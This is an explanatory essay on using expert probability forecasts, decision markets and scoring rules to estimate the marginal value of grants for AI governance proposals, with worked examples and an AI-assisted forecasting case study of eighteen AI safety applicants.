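# Using expert forecasts to value extra funding for AI governance proposals

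## What experts are asked and how their answers become a value per dollar

AI governance covers the laws, rules, treaties, standards and company practices meant to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Foundations and wealthy donors pay researchers and campaigners to work on such measures, but they see more promising applications than they can fund. To choose among them, a funder can ask experts how likely each measure is to take effect with a grant and without one. The funder then multiplies the difference between the two probabilities by the good the measure would do, and divides by the size of the grant to estimate what the next dollar would achieve.

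A recent call for applications shows the sums involved. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make advanced AI safe. The call was open until 23 October 2026, and most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The total would cover about five grants of $2 million.

Suppose a funder is choosing between two applicants. One wants to campaign for a law that makes AI developers report serious accidents to a regulator, and the other for a treaty under which states inspect each other's data centres. The law and the treaty are the governance proposals, while the grant pays only for people to draft, argue and hold meetings. Whether either proposal is implemented, meaning that it takes effect, depends mostly on legislators, diplomats, companies and events. Implementation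 needs a stated test and a date, such as "the reporting duty legally binds at least one developer by 31 December 2028". Otherwise two experts can expect exactly the same events and still give very different probabilities.

### Who pays, and how funders decide now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it made about $409 million of AI safety grants in 2025 and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Manifund also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, about $100 million each from Macroscopic and Astralis, and $64 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). These totals include both technical research and governance.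 More money may come from Anthropic and its co-founders. After the company's stock market listing, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their equity, but nobody knows how much of that will go to governance.

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained that the major AI safety funders judged most governance grants informally. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighed them holistically. It turned down the Center in a letter that contained no scores or benchmarks, explaining that the group's counterfactual impact (the difference it made beyond what would have happened anyway) fell short of a high bar for advocacy organisations.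 Green-Lowe objected that nobody had explained where the bar was or how anyone had measured the impact. Green-Lowe had a stake in the matter, since several of these funders had refused the Center money and it had ceased operations. Much of the evidence is the Center's own correspondence.

In response, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that has since closed, doubted that any working fund used formalised criteria. Another had once suggested comparing grants by the "micro-dooms" they averted, a micro-doom being a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. That manager had since concluded that correct cost-effectiveness estimates were very difficult and that funders mostly had to make qualitative best guesses. A third grantmaker feared that applicants would chase any explicit target, for example by filling their diaries with pointless meetings. Funders did use some numbers.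 The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, and Longview attaches quantitative predictions to the grants it recommends.

Green-Lowe's remedy was a written rubric, with points for things like meetings held, papers published or staff experience. A rubric would probably make decisions more consistent and would certainly make them easier to contest. But Open Philanthropy's stated reason for refusing was insufficient counterfactual impact, which points for activity don't measure. A group could earn every point while campaigning for a bill that would have passed anyway.

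### Why agreement is not enough

*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of 51 experts on 50 safety and governance practices for "AGI labs", the companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The team, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), approached 92 people from the labs, universities and civil society. Each statement took the form "AGI labs should…", and respondents rated their agreement on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, or answered that they did not know.

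For all but one of the practices, most respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should adopt it. On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, and support for seven practices reached 98%. The lowest-scoring practice, notifying other labs before deploying powerful models, still scored on the positive side of the scale.

A funder can't rank grants by these agreement scores, partly because they crowd near the top of the scale but mainly because respondents judged only what labs ought to do. Nobody asked them how likely the labs were to do it, what a campaign would cost, or whether money would make any difference. Assessing a model's risks before release got the highest average score of the fifty practices. If the leading companies would do that anyway, a grant to promote it would achieve almost nothing. A practice much lower on the list could be a better use of money if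 the companies are undecided about it and a few hundred thousand dollars of technical drafting would persuade them to adopt it. The scale also has no fixed unit of benefit. A respondent can "strongly agree" both that labs need a board risk committee and that they should pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities, while thinking the pause a thousand times more important.

Schuett and colleagues meant their survey to help identify best practices, so these limits are not faults in it. A funder can reasonably use its results as a first filter, to reject proposals that experts think are harmful. To choose among the rest, the funder needs another kind of expert elicitation, a structured process in which people with relevant knowledge give numerical judgements about what the grant would change.

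### The formula

The expert answers two questions about each proposal. For the accident-reporting law, the first might be, "If the funder gives nothing, what is the chance that the duty legally binds at least one developer by 31 December 2028?" The answer is the baseline probability, which should account for what other donors would do if this funder gave nothing. The second question is the same except that the funder gives a stated amount, such as $1 million by March 2027. Its answer is the funded probability. Both questions must be worded so that the answers reflect what the money would cause, which is harder than it seems.

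The funding gain is the difference between the two answers in percentage points. For example, a rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of 20 points. It is also a relative increase of 50%, but using that figure instead will make the calculation wrong.

What follows is ordinary expected value. Without the grant, the world gets the benefit of the proposal with the baseline probability and otherwise gets nothing. With the grant, it gets the same benefit with the funded probability. Subtracting the first expectation from the second and dividing by what the grant costs gives:

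marginal value = (funded probability − baseline probability) × value if implemented ÷ cost

The value if implemented is how much better the world would be, in expectation, with the proposal in force than without it. Any unit works for ranking if every proposal uses the same one. A funder concerned only with catastrophe could use micro-dooms averted. Coefficient Giving, for example, restricts its AI governance call to work with likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A funder who also cares about other harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, needs a broader unit or a way to convert between two units. This value is hard to estimate, and the same experts need not estimate it, because someone who knows how a bill moves through committee may not know how much safer it would make people.

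Cost is the total amount the funder pays, in dollars. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors fund projects jointly, charges a 5% fee on each grant, so a $1 million grant made there costs $1.05 million.

The answer is therefore in units of good per dollar, though units per million dollars are easier to read. It measures the marginal value of funding, meaning the good that extra money would do, because a campaign can have achieved a lot per dollar already spent and still have no use for more. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaker that grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, draws the same distinction in *Our grantmaking process*. It considers how a group might use additional funding as well as how cost-effective its existing work is.

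### Two proposals and a million dollars

In this example, proposal A is the reporting law, proposal B is the inspection treaty, and the numbers are invented. The funder has $1 million and can back only one of them. That amount is realistic, since grants under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance typically run from $200,000 to $2 million a year.

| Proposal | Baseline probability | Funded probability | Funding gain | Value if implemented | Expected good from $1 million |
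|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reporting law | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1 unit | 0.20 units |
| B, inspection treaty | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 15 units | 0.30 units |
| B, with a smaller gain | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 15 units | 0.15 units |

On the first estimates, the funder should back the treaty, even though it has a 96% chance of failing and the law will probably pass. Many funders in this field accept that reasoning. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says it is open to work with a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough, and gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely or that may influence several of them.

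The last row is a problem because a small change in the experts' answers can reverse the ranking. If they put the treaty's gain at one point instead of two, its value falls from 0.30 units to 0.15, below the law's 0.20. The break-even gain is 1⅓ points (0.20 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.0133), and experts may not be able to tell a gain of one point from a gain of two for a treaty that nobody has drafted yet. Rounding alone can hide the difference. An expert who thinks 2.4% and 3.6% but writes down 2% and 4% raises the gain from 1.2 points, worth 0.18 units, to 2 points, worth 0.30.

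An error of one point in the law's funding gain shifts its score by only 0.01 units, while the same error for the treaty shifts the treaty's score by 0.15. The funder should therefore focus on estimating the small probabilities attached to large values. These are also the hardest to check against a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, because few similar events have happened. Anchoring can distort them too, because a number already in view influences the next estimate. An expert who has just written 2% may choose a funded probability because it looks like a reasonable increase. Scepticism can also lead experts to answer low because they doubt the risk, the policy, the power of money or the whole exercise, though sometimes they will be right.

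An error in the value term can also flip the ranking. With a gain of two points, the treaty ties with the law if it is worth 10 units instead of 15, and ranks below it if it is worth less than 10. A drop of one third in either the value or the gain alone is enough to produce a tie.

### Refinements

The simple formula covers only one grant size, two outcomes and one donor. Each correction below requires more work from the experts, who are usually busy and often unpaid, so a funder should make only the corrections that might change which proposal ranks first. Each example starts from the original figures, 0.20 units for the law and 0.30 for the treaty.

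Diminishing returns affect every grant, and the formula gives only the average value of a dollar across the whole million. Suppose the first $250,000 for the law pays for a good lawyer and a coalition organiser and raises its chances by 12 points, while the remaining $750,000 adds only 8. The early money then does good at a rate of 0.48 units per million and the later money at about 0.11. If the treaty's gain is proportional to spending, putting $250,000 into the law and $750,000 into the treaty yields 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345 units, more than the 0.30 from giving the treaty the whole million. A funder should keep moving money towards the proposal where the next dollar does more good, until it would do equal good in either or one proposal can use no more. Returns can also rise at first, if a campaign below a certain size is hopeless, and in that case splitting the money may waste it.

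Legislatures seldom pass exactly what campaigners drafted, so the estimate should include each version that might take effect. For each version, the change in probability due to the grant is multiplied by the version's value, and the results are added together. Suppose a weaker reporting law, voluntary for small developers, is worth 0.4 units, compared with 1 unit for the full law. Without the grant, the full law has a 40% chance and the weaker one 20%. With the grant, the full law rises to 60% and the weaker one drops to 15%, since some of the parliaments that pass the full law would otherwise have passed the weaker one. The total is 0.20 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.18 units. For the treaty, the correction may raise the estimate instead. If a looser agreement to exchange inspectors' reports is worth 3 units and the grant lifts its chances from 5% to 9%, it adds 0.12 units, bringing the treaty's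 score to 0.42. Asking experts to forecast only the full version therefore undervalues ambitious proposals that have useful fallback versions.

Timing raises a similar problem, because "implemented by the end of 2028" treats a proposal implemented in 2031 the same as one that never is. An analyst can instead spread the value over the years in which the proposal would have an effect, and estimate how much the grant changes the chance that it is in force in each year. The expected good is then the sum over years of (F − B) × v, where F and B are the chances that the proposal is in force that year with and without the grant, and v is the value of having it in force for that year. If the law's 1 unit is spread evenly over ten years, each year is worth 0.1, and a gain of 20 points lasting all ten years gives 0.20 units, as before. If in half of those extra successes the law would have passed three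 years later anyway, the gain is 20 points for three years and 10 points for seven, and the total falls to 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13 units.

A grant can also add value that the simple formula misses by bringing a law into force sooner. In the 40% of cases where the law would have met the deadline without help, the grant might still bring it into force a year earlier, which is worth another 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 units. Funders may also value some years more than others. A funder who expects the most dangerous period to fall in 2028 will give little credit to a law that arrives in 2031, and for that funder most of the grant's value may come from speeding up the law.

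Other donors complicate the baseline. Experts asked about a world where "the funder gives nothing" easily slip into imagining one where nobody gives anything. Suppose the law has a 40% chance of passing with no money and a 60% chance with $1 million, and there is a 50% chance that somebody else would supply the million if this funder declined. The true baseline is then 50%, so the funding gain is 10 percentage points and funding the law is worth 0.10 units, half the first estimate. But when this funder pays, the other donor may have $1 million free for something else. If that donor's next choice would do 0.12 units of good, a 50% chance of freeing the money is worth 0.06 units, which brings the total to 0.16.

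Lightcone Commons points out that investors all want to be first into a good company, whereas charitable funders all want to be last, so that they can save money for the things only they care about. Its solution is for funders who want the same project to share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. A funder giving $1 million alongside one giving $3 million would pay a quarter. This may well be fair, but it changes what the smaller funder gets for its money. If the larger funder would have paid the full cost anyway, the smaller contribution doesn't change the proposal's chances, and its value comes from what the larger funder does with the money it saves.

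A grant can also attract other funding. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of SFF, offered $10 million to the first Lightcone Commons round on condition that other funders put in $10 million, according to Manifund. A dollar that helps meet such a condition brings in another dollar, and the funded probability should reflect both. The funder should then subtract whatever good the second dollar would have done elsewhere.

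Counting the names of possible funders overstates the chance that someone else would replace a missing grant. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient Giving, supplies $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and went into the first Lightcone Commons round, so an expert who lists three possible funders may be counting one fortune three times. The fortunes also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI company valuations, and asks how likely those valuations are to fall by something like 80% within two years. In such a crash, fewer donors could replace a missing grant, so the baseline would drop and the remaining money would make more difference. One of the people whose comments Chen collected raised the opposite possibility, that funding would be worth much less after a crash. These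 could both be true, since the first effect is on the probabilities and the second is on the value term.

The last refinement accounts for harm. Some harm belongs in the value if implemented, which is an average over good and bad results. The treaty's 15 units might stand for an 80% chance that inspections work, worth 20 units, and a 20% chance that they mostly help spies, doing 5 units of harm (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15). Other harm comes from the campaign itself, whether or not the proposal takes effect. A clumsy push for inspections could make a government more resistant to every later agreement. If the grant adds one percentage point to the chance of a backlash that would do 12 units of harm, the funder should subtract 0.12 from the treaty's score. That leaves 0.18, so the law again scores higher.

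Funders do worry about this, but so far they ask for opinions in a coarser form. In 2026 the corporation that runs SFF's grant rounds set up a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on grants whose balance of good and bad effects was in dispute. It asked them to answer positive, negative or abstain on some 30 to 35 proposed grants. Manifund notes that the panel is only advisory. A "negative" is a warning, but it doesn't show how large the harm would be, or whether the problem is the policy itself or a reckless campaign for a good policy. Probabilities can separate those two cases, provided the form lets experts say that a grant would lower the chance of implementation. The question "by how much would this grant raise the chance of implementation?" leaves no natural way to say so. If experts are asked for the two probabilities separately, they can put 2% for the treaty without the grant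 and 1% with it.

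## Wording the question so that it measures what the money causes

The formula needs two probabilities that differ only because of the money. If anything else changes between the two questions, or if experts read the same question differently, subtracting one answer from the other gives a poor measure of the grant's effect.

### What a usable question must fix

A funder considering the accident-reporting law might ask, "How likely is it that AI companies will have to report serious accidents, if we back this campaign?" One expert will picture a national law and another a promise from the leading companies. They may also disagree about which accidents are serious, how long the campaign has, and whether "back" means $50,000 or $5 million. Even if they agreed on all of that, the funder would also need their estimates of the probability without the funding to work out how much difference the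 money makes.

A better version describes the event once and then asks about it twice:

> **The event.** By 31 December 2028, a law passed after today is in force in the applicant's country and requires at least one company that trains general-purpose AI models to tell a public regulator, within 30 days, about any accident in which its model contributed to a death. The attached bill is an example, but any law that fits this description counts. Voluntary codes do not count, nor does a law that does not yet bind anyone.
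>
> **A.** The funder gives this campaign nothing before 2029. What is the chance of the event?
>
> **B.** The funder pays the applicant $1 million by 31 March 2027, which buys two lawyers and a coalition organiser for two years. What is the chance of the event?
>
> In both cases, a coin toss decided whether the applicant got the money. Other donors know what the funder gives and do whatever you expect them to do.

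The test of whether a proposal has been implemented is the hardest part of the question to write. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* proposes asking whether US law will require outside testing of AI systems before their public release by the end of 2028. That question needed definitions of "public release" (roughly, anyone in some country can pay for access through a website) and of the testers' independence. A tester doesn't count as independent if its key staff own shares in the developer or have been friends with its managers for more than a year. A strict judge could therefore answer "no" even if Congress had passed almost exactly the law that campaigners wanted.

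People who bet on such questions have coined the word "rulescuck" for someone who loses an otherwise far-sighted bet on a technicality, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A technicality can mislead a funder even before the question is settled, because an expert who spots it will give a low probability, and the funder will mistake that for doubt about the campaign. It helps to state the purpose of the test and name a person who will settle doubtful cases.

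The question should also describe the money carefully, because money is interchangeable inside an organisation. If a grant is meant for two lawyers but the applicant already has enough money to hire them, the grant may really pay for a fundraiser or another campaign. Experts should see the applicant's budget with and without the grant.

Asking experts to allow for other donors requires two judgements that few people can make equally well. Someone who knows how a parliament works may have no idea which foundations are looking for projects. The funder can instead ask the parliamentary expert how likely the law is to pass if the campaign raises nothing, and how likely it is to pass if the campaign raises $1 million from any source. It can then ask its own staff how likely another donor is to step in, and combine the answers to calculate the baseline.

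### Why "given that we fund it" misleads

Many funders would naturally ask, "How likely is success, given that we fund it?" An expert who reasons well will answer with a number that differs from the funded probability. The funder's staff study applications, call references and turn many applicants down, so their decision to pay for a campaign is evidence that it was promising. The expert should raise the estimate accordingly, but that increase is not an effect of the money.

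Suppose 100 campaigns look identical to an outside expert, but 50 are good and 50 are weak. A good campaign has a 50% chance of success without a grant and 60% with one. A weak campaign has a 10% chance without a grant and 20% with one, so a grant adds 10 percentage points in either case. The funder can back 50 campaigns, and its staff are fairly good at telling good campaigns from weak ones, so they choose 40 good ones and 10 weak ones. On average, 26 of the 50 funded campaigns succeed (24 good and 2 weak), compared with 9 of the 50 unfunded ones (5 good and 4 weak).

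| Who receives the 50 grants | Success rate with a grant | Success rate without | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 good, 10 weak | 52% | 18% | 34 points |
| 25 good, 25 weak (coin toss) | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 10 good, 40 weak | 28% | 42% | −14 points |

An expert who answers the conditional question perfectly will therefore report a gain of 34 points, more than three times the grants' true effect. In the last row, the funder leaves the strongest campaigns to other donors and supports the ones nobody else wants. Its grants help just as much, but the same question makes them look harmful.

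The bias disappears if the expert already knows everything that will sway the funder, because the expert then learns nothing from the decision. The best protection is therefore to show experts the full application and the staff's notes. When references are confidential, as they often are, the coin toss in the repaired question is meant to make experts ignore what a grant would reveal about the applicant, although some will probably forget to.

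### Betting on the outcome of a choice

Economists and bloggers have argued over the same problem in "decision markets", which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in a 1999 article as a way for organisations to compare their options. For a grant, people would bet in one market on whether the law passes if the funder pays, and in another on whether it passes if the funder doesn't. Until the funder decides, the two prices serve as the two probabilities. The organiser then cancels the bets in the market for the option the funder didn't choose and returns the money. Hanson later suggested the method to the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) gives the example of an aid organisation that lets traders predict how far a water purification project would cut a region's death rate, and then compares it with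 rival projects.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that such prices track correlation. Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision market. The market gives P(A|B), the chance of A if we observe B, but the decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if we bring B about. For example, traders might expect Tesla's shares to fall if its board dismissed Elon Musk, even if they think a new chief executive would do slightly better, because they believe a board chair who fires Musk must be hostile enough to damage the company in other ways. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made a similar argument in 2015 using an election.

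The bias can remain even if the organisation promises to follow the prices. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins, where a contract pays $1 for heads and the organiser flips only the coin whose contracts cost more. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for B if somebody might discover which kind it is before the market closes. If B turns out to be heads, their contracts will pay $1, and if it turns out to be tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it and the traders will get their money back.

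Another blogger ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before it closed. By then, traders had bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices go wrong in these cases but says organisations can avoid them. The bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. An organisation should therefore let people with inside information trade, announce when it will decide, and decide as soon as prices have settled. If the timing is uncertain, it can add "wait" as a third option each time it might decide.

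Funders tend to follow the sequence Hanson warns against. A typical funder might ask outside experts for an early opinion, spend two months on interviews and references, and then choose. The applicants most like coin B are those whose prospects depend on something the interviews will reveal, such as whether a minister has privately promised support. Early forecasts "given that we fund it" will overstate their prospects, because the funder will reject the ones that turn out to be hopeless. Hanson's advice works for grants if the funder finishes its investigation first, shares the results with the experts, and decides soon after they answer.

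Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, used a decision market to award real grants in 2025. About 430 forecasters traded play money on 22 projects, and the five projects with the highest forecasts each received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens (OP). Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* records that forecasters had to estimate how much the value of the assets users deposited in each project would grow over 84 days "if they receive 100K OP". Nobody asked them what would happen without the tokens, so even a perfect forecaster would have given the highest forecasts to projects that were growing fast and didn't need the money.

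Optimism then compared the winners with the other projects. The grants seemed to have made the winners grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. The tokens may still have helped, since the estimate stayed positive and five winners are too few to rule out an effect.

### Paying for accuracy when only one forecast meets the facts

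A funder that pays experts for accuracy to encourage honest answers can check only their forecasts for the choice it makes. If it makes the grant, for example, nobody learns whether the law would have passed without it. The forecasting site Metaculus has paired questions of the form "if X happens" and "if X doesn't happen", and it scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

That does no harm while the forecasts have no effect on X. But when they guide a decision, an expert can influence which forecast gets tested. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the higher market forecast of finishing a project on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%, and it rewards traders for improving its forecasts. A trader who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing by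 being honest, since the manager will hire B and the forecast for B was already right. If the trader instead raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager will hire A and the trader will profit from the correction to A's forecast.

Paying a single expert creates a different incentive, to push the funder towards whichever choice has the most predictable outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to grants. Suppose a law has a 25% chance of passing without a grant and 50% with one, and the funder pays the expert $100 × (1 − squared error). If the expert gives honest forecasts, the funder makes the grant and the expert can expect $75. If the expert falsely says that the grant would lower the chance to 20%, the funder declines. The expert is then scored only on the honest 25% forecast for no grant, and can expect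 $81.25. This incentive works against grants that turn a likely failure into an even contest, which are often the grants a funder most wants to find.

Chen and colleagues showed that randomising the decision restores the incentive for honesty. Suppose the funder promises to follow the forecasts nine times out of ten and do the opposite the tenth time, and divides the expert's payment by the probability of whatever it ended up doing. The expert's expected payments are then:

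honest: 0.9 × ($75 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × ($81.25 ÷ 0.1) = $156.25

lying: 0.9 × ($81.25 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × ($66 ÷ 0.1) = $147.25

The $66 is what a forecast of 20% earns on average when the true chance is 50%. The probabilities cancel, so the expert is in effect paid for both forecasts and can't gain by influencing the decision. Chen and colleagues also proved that a payment rule can always make honesty the single best strategy only if every available choice has some chance of being taken.

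A serious drawback of this is that the funder must sometimes refuse its best applicant or pay for a campaign that experts think is useless or harmful. In the example, the largest possible payment to the expert is about $111 when the funder follows the forecasts and $1,000 when it doesn't. If the funder cuts the chance of going against the forecasts to one in a hundred, the largest payment rises to $10,000. Hudson doubts that human decision-makers can commit to choosing sufficiently bad options at random, and a foundation's trustees would find such a choice hard to explain.

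Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, suggests a cheaper version, in which an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A funder with 40 successful applicants would drop two by lottery. The lottery would never make it pay for a bad campaign, and would fairly test some baseline forecasts, but it wouldn't test forecasts of how applicants rejected on merit would have done with funding. Comparing dropped applicants with funded ones would eventually measure the funding gain directly, but at two a round that would take many years.

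Researchers have run a randomised decision market successfully, though not for grants. For *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published findings would hold up if the experiments were repeated. The team then repeated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the remaining 17 at random, so that every study had some chance of selection. Ten of the top 12 findings held up, against four of the bottom 12. Busy people can therefore understand such a scheme and give useful forecasts under it. But repeating an experiment doesn't change whether its finding is true, whereas a grant is meant to change whether a law passes, so the study is no evidence that experts can estimate how much a grant would raise a law's chance of passing.

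Each way of avoiding the lottery gives up something the funder needs. Hudson proposes paying two or more forecasters according to how much better each one does than the others. Forecasters then gain nothing by steering the funder towards a predictable choice, because that raises everyone's score equally. But the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and they have only a weak reason to be honest about the option not taken, which is one of the two forecasts needed to calculate the gain from funding. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, consider asking one expert for a recommendation and rewarding the expert when things go well. The funder would then have to measure how well things went, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a treaty prevented.

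Few experts who answer a funder's questionnaire are paid for accuracy, so they have little reason to distort their forecasts in these ways. But many have friends among the applicants or have championed particular policies for years. Chen and colleagues leave such outside interests out of their model, and accuracy payments of a realistic size are unlikely to outweigh them.

### Forecasting the law itself or a sign of progress

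Scoring is also slow when the event is a law that may take effect in 2028. Forecasters can instead predict a proxy outcome, an observable event that stands in for the one the funder cares about. For the reporting law, the proxy might be a committee hearing, a citation in a government document, or twenty legislators signing a statement of support.

Forecasting implementation keeps the question close to the formula, but the answers are nearly impossible to check when the probabilities are small. If a funder backed 50 treaties and each grant raised the chance of success from 2% to 4%, it could expect two successes instead of one. But even if the grants did nothing, there would be about a one-in-four chance of two or more successes. A proxy event happens sooner and more often, and a grant may move its probability by 20 or 30 points, which experts can judge more easily.

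Converting a proxy into the chance of a law brings back the problem of correlation. Committees mostly give hearings to bills that already have support, so comparing bills with and without hearings can overstate the effect of a hearing. Suppose a grant raises the chance of a committee hearing from 30% to 60%, and in the past 40% of bills with a hearing became law, against 10% of those without. Multiplying the two 30-point differences gives a 9-point increase in the chance of a law. If a hearing won by lobbying raises a bill's chance only from 10% to 15%, the increase is 1.5 points. The campaign might also help in ways that the proxy misses, for example by persuading a minister to impose the duty by regulation, without a hearing.

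Proxies that are easy to check can also be poor measures of what the funder wanted to know. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an initial plan to ask whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, as a proxy for how far one can trust them. Many of the commitments turned out to be too vague. Anthropic, for instance, had promised security that made theft by certain attackers "unlikely", without defining the word. One of the replacement questions was about who would join Anthropic's board. Anyone can verify the answer, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the company keeps its promises.

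The grants contest at Optimism went wrong in a similar way. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that traders ranked the project Rocket Pool first and a committee of experienced grantmakers ranked it second. The traders expected its deposits to grow by $59 million, but measured growth was zero. People had apparently credited Rocket Pool with the spread of its token through other projects, which the official definition excluded.

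A funder can ask experts to forecast both implementation and the proxy, using the chance of implementation in the formula and the proxy as an early check on the experts. For the reporting law, it could ask about a hearing by the end of 2027 and a binding duty by the end of 2028. It would then learn a year earlier which experts had forecast the campaign's progress well, although skill at predicting hearings may not carry over to predicting laws.

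## Forecasts made at several funding levels

Nobody appears to have published human experts' estimates of how likely AI governance proposals are to take effect at different budgets. The closest substitutes are an AI system's forecasts for 18 groups and researchers seeking donations, and a campaign group's estimate of its own chances of success.

Several panels have come close to making such forecasts. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), 14 workshop participants scored possible priorities in AI security, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The organisers then ranked the priorities by importance relative to effort, allowing for how much other people were already doing. This ranking resembles value divided by cost, except that effort means things like organisational complexity and coordination, which a funder can't convert into dollars. A funder also can't use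 it to work out how much another million dollars would raise the chance of achieving a priority.

In 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop where its professional forecasters and subject experts assessed policy directions for reducing AI risk. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, covered goals more specific than reducing extreme risk from AI. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) invited people to bet on which research projects would succeed, so that Geodesic could choose among them. These exercises help compare different options, but not the same option at two budgets.

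### Eighteen applicants at three grant sizes

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, a case study from August 2026, used an AI system to make that comparison. FutureSearch sells the forecasting tool, so the study is also an advertisement for it.

In late July, the company used its own research software and four copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search fundraising sites for open AI safety proposals. The search found about two dozen, and 18 made the final list, with requests ranging from $50,000 to $2.9 million. Some applicants campaign for laws, while others do technical research, train newcomers or support journalism, so only part of the list concerns governance.

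The forecasting system considered three donations to each applicant: nothing, the full amount it still needed, and an amount in between. On average, the system ran 78 searches and read 39 web pages per proposal. Forecasting all 54 scenarios cost $57, or about $3 per proposal, which is less than most human experts would charge for that much research.

Forecasters estimated the effect of each donation, taking into account money from other donors. For example, one grants website listed $0 in funding for Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, but he had already raised about $52,000 on another.

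To compare such different projects, FutureSearch asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would do something on the public record that required real commitment and relied on work the project had produced after 1 August 2026. Each applicant got its own version of this question. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, would need 250 sitting parliamentarians from the European Parliament or any G7 country except the United States to be listed by name on its campaign statements. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, would need two leading AI companies or government institutes to document using its tools in official evaluations. Passing citations and attention on social media didn't count.

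These are all proxy outcomes, and none is a law or treaty taking effect. The shared test also excluded projects that it couldn't measure well, such as Mox, a community resource, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise public awareness. Their absence doesn't imply a low score.

The cut-off date helps isolate the effect of new money, since a grant can't change what a group has already published. But it makes the forecasts a poor guide to a group's overall influence. The AI Futures Project published its best-known scenario, "AI 2027", before the cut-off, so it won't count towards the group's forecasts even if governments cite it repeatedly.

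The table gives seven of the 18 results. The last column divides the gain from the full grant by its cost.

| Applicant | Success by the end of 2028 | Chance with $0 | Chance with a partial grant | Chance with the full grant | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians sign | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1 million) | 3.1 |
| Evitable | 2 national politicians or civil society groups join or cite its campaigns | 57% | 71% ($300,000) | 83% ($1.49 million) | 1.7 |
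| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | 41% | 52% ($100,000) | 62% ($370,000) | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its work on proving how a developer trained a model | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47 million) | 0.6 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt 2 of its outputs | 16% | 20% ($20,000) | 26% ($50,000) | 20.0 |
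| PauseAI US | 10 members of Congress sign its public letter | 7% | 10% ($100,000) | 15% ($450,000) | 1.8 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 2 official proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 79% ($50,000) | 81% ($171,000) | 1.8 |

### What the money buys

FutureSearch sorted its results by the gain from a full grant, which puts ControlAI first with 31 points, but FutureSearch warned that this wasn't an order of merit. Dividing the gain by cost changes the order a great deal. AI Safety Camp, which asked for only $50,000, rises from joint twelfth to first, while ControlAI falls to sixth and Evitable, a campaign group, drops from second to thirteenth.

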